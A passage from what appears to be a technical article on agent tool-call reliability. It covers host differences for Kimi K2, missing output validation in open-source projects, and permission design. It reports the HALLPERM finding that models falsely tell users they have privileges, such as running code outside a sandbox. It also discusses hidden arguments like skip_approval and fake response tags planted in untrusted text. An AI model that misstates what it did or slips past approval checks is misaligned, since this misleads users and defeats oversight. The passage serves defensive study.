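| SGLang | 73.1 | 95.5 |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4 | 95.7 |
| Together | 72.0 | 84.6 |

With K2-0905, more than a quarter of the calls from Together broke the schema, while four other companies in the table had no errors. A good result with one version doesn't guarantee one with the other. DeepInfra fell from 100% to 86.9%, while AtlasCloud rose from 72.4% to 95.7%.

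A host can also behave differently even when all its calls fit the schema. Every K2-0905 call from Groq fitted the schema, but Groq's trigger similarity was only 69.5%. K2 Thinking called tools in 3,657 responses on Chutes and 1,958 on Moonshot's API, so many of the calls on Chutes were probably unnecessary.

Moonshot competes with these hosts and uses its own API as the standard, which is a reason for caution. But it has published the test program and half of the requests, so a host can check the result.

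The causes are mostly in the software around the model. Besides the missing marker that opens the assistant's turn, vLLM describes a fault in which the server converted an empty message into a list. The chat template was written for plain text, so it printed the list's code into the prompt. Moonshot advises hosts to use the corrected versions of the template and parser, fix old identifiers, and constrain the output to the schema.

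The test's successor also covers faults unrelated to tool calls. According to Kimi, it first checks that the host applies the right sampling settings, and it uses long mathematics problems to reveal errors from compressed model weights. Kimi promises a public ranking of hosts, but the announcement gives scores only for Kimi's own API.

Other open models vary between hosts too, although the available comparisons don't measure tool calls. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services running gpt-oss-120B and found that their scores on competition mathematics spanned 9.5 points. *DiFR* (2025) found that hosts of Llama 3.1 8B differed substantially in how closely they matched a reference installation. It also warns that a harmless change of chat template can look the same as a badly compressed model. A developer who changes hosts should therefore repeat the tool-call tests, even if the model's name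 stays the same.

### Projects without output validation

Many projects seem to skip even the first checks. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 692 open-source projects that use language models. It covers nine code smells, which are practices that tend to cause trouble without necessarily being bugs. One of them, "No Structured Output", means that a program expects structured data from a model but has no schema, parser or similar validation for it. The paper's tool found 3,495 occurrences of this smell across 302 projects (43.6%).

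To test the tool, annotators examined 381 files by hand. For this smell, 26 of the tool's 30 alerts were right, and it missed eight real cases. The tool reads one file at a time, so it may flag a project that validates the output in another file. Its rule, as described, also looks for model calls without a structured format but doesn't check whether later code depends on one, so some flagged calls may produce text that only a person reads.

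The 43.6% is thus a rough estimate of how common the practice is, and it includes programs that aren't agents. It doesn't measure how often those programs fail or cover the fourth and fifth checks, because a project that enforces a schema and then pays out €4,900 for a lamp would not trigger this alert.

### A valid call may still be forbidden

A schema describes what input a tool accepts, but not who may use the tool or when. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) explains that MCP leaves those decisions to the application that runs the agent, and that users typically approve a whole tool rather than a particular call. If a user lets an agent read one public issue through a GitHub tool, the agent may gain access to every repository the tool can reach. In the shop, general approval of `issue_refund` would allow a refund of €4,900 as well as one of €49.

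The schema may not list every argument the tool accepts. In *HALLPERM*, Alam, Ahad and colleagues tested whether models guess at undocumented arguments. They wrote six imaginary tools. Five had risky arguments that the server would silently accept but that the schema shown to the model left out. For example, the refund service might accept `skip_approval`. The sixth, a weather tool, had none and served as a control. Sixteen models received four versions of a request for each tool, under two system prompts, for a total of 768 cases.

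Only six cases (0.78%) contained a risky hidden argument, but the study counted 65.95% in which the model's text claimed or implied a privilege the model didn't have. In one example, a user asked Llama-3.1-8B to run code outside the sandbox, the isolated environment where code normally runs. The model told the user that the code would run outside, but the call contained only the code, so the server would have run it inside the sandbox.

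The first system prompt told models to try to do the task even if the schema lacked a feature they needed. The second told them to use only documented arguments and to inform the user if these weren't enough. Hidden arguments fell from 0.93% to 0.60%, but that is a difference of about two calls, too small to show that the stricter prompt worked. False claims rose slightly, from 64.6% to 67.3%.

The rate of false claims is less certain than it looks. Alam and colleagues used a list of keywords such as "bypass" to select suspicious responses, then had GPT-4o-mini judge them. The rate for the code tool was 100%. It seems unlikely that none of the 16 models ever declined plainly, so the judge may have counted some refusals that mentioned the sandbox as false claims. The researchers acknowledge that the judge may be biased. They also ran each case only once. Because they connected no real tools,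 the study measures only what the models wrote and can't show what would have happened.

A server that rejects unknown arguments makes hidden ones harmless, and an enforced schema that forbids additional properties stops the model from writing them. Neither measure affects what the model tells the user. The program can take the confirmation from the payment record, so that the customer reads "€49.00 refunded" only if the shop has paid it.

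Untrusted text, such as an email or a web page, can contain fake response tags, so the program can't rely on tags for security. It has to base permissions on information that the text can't change, such as the customer's logged-in account and the shop's own rules.

Several designs build this separation into the system. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes CaMeL, which keeps the agent's plan separate from the data it reads, so untrusted data can't change what a tool may do. *AC4A* (2026) grants permissions for particular actions on particular resources, and the user can view and remove them in a dashboard. In *FAVA* (2026), a language model translates the task into a structured list of permissions, but a formal check decides whether a call may run. The check can guarantee only that the call fits the list, so a mistake in the translation could still permit too much.

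Permissions also go out of date. *Always-On Agents* warns that an agent can keep a permission long after the user's consent has lapsed, and that usually no mechanism detects this. The shop's program should therefore check the customer's rights and the refund limit immediately before each payment, not just at the start of the conversation. If a refund needs approval, the error message can name a tool for requesting it. In Xu and Wu's test, agents told only that they lacked permission never recovered. In this case, though, the agent should stop until a person has approved the payment.
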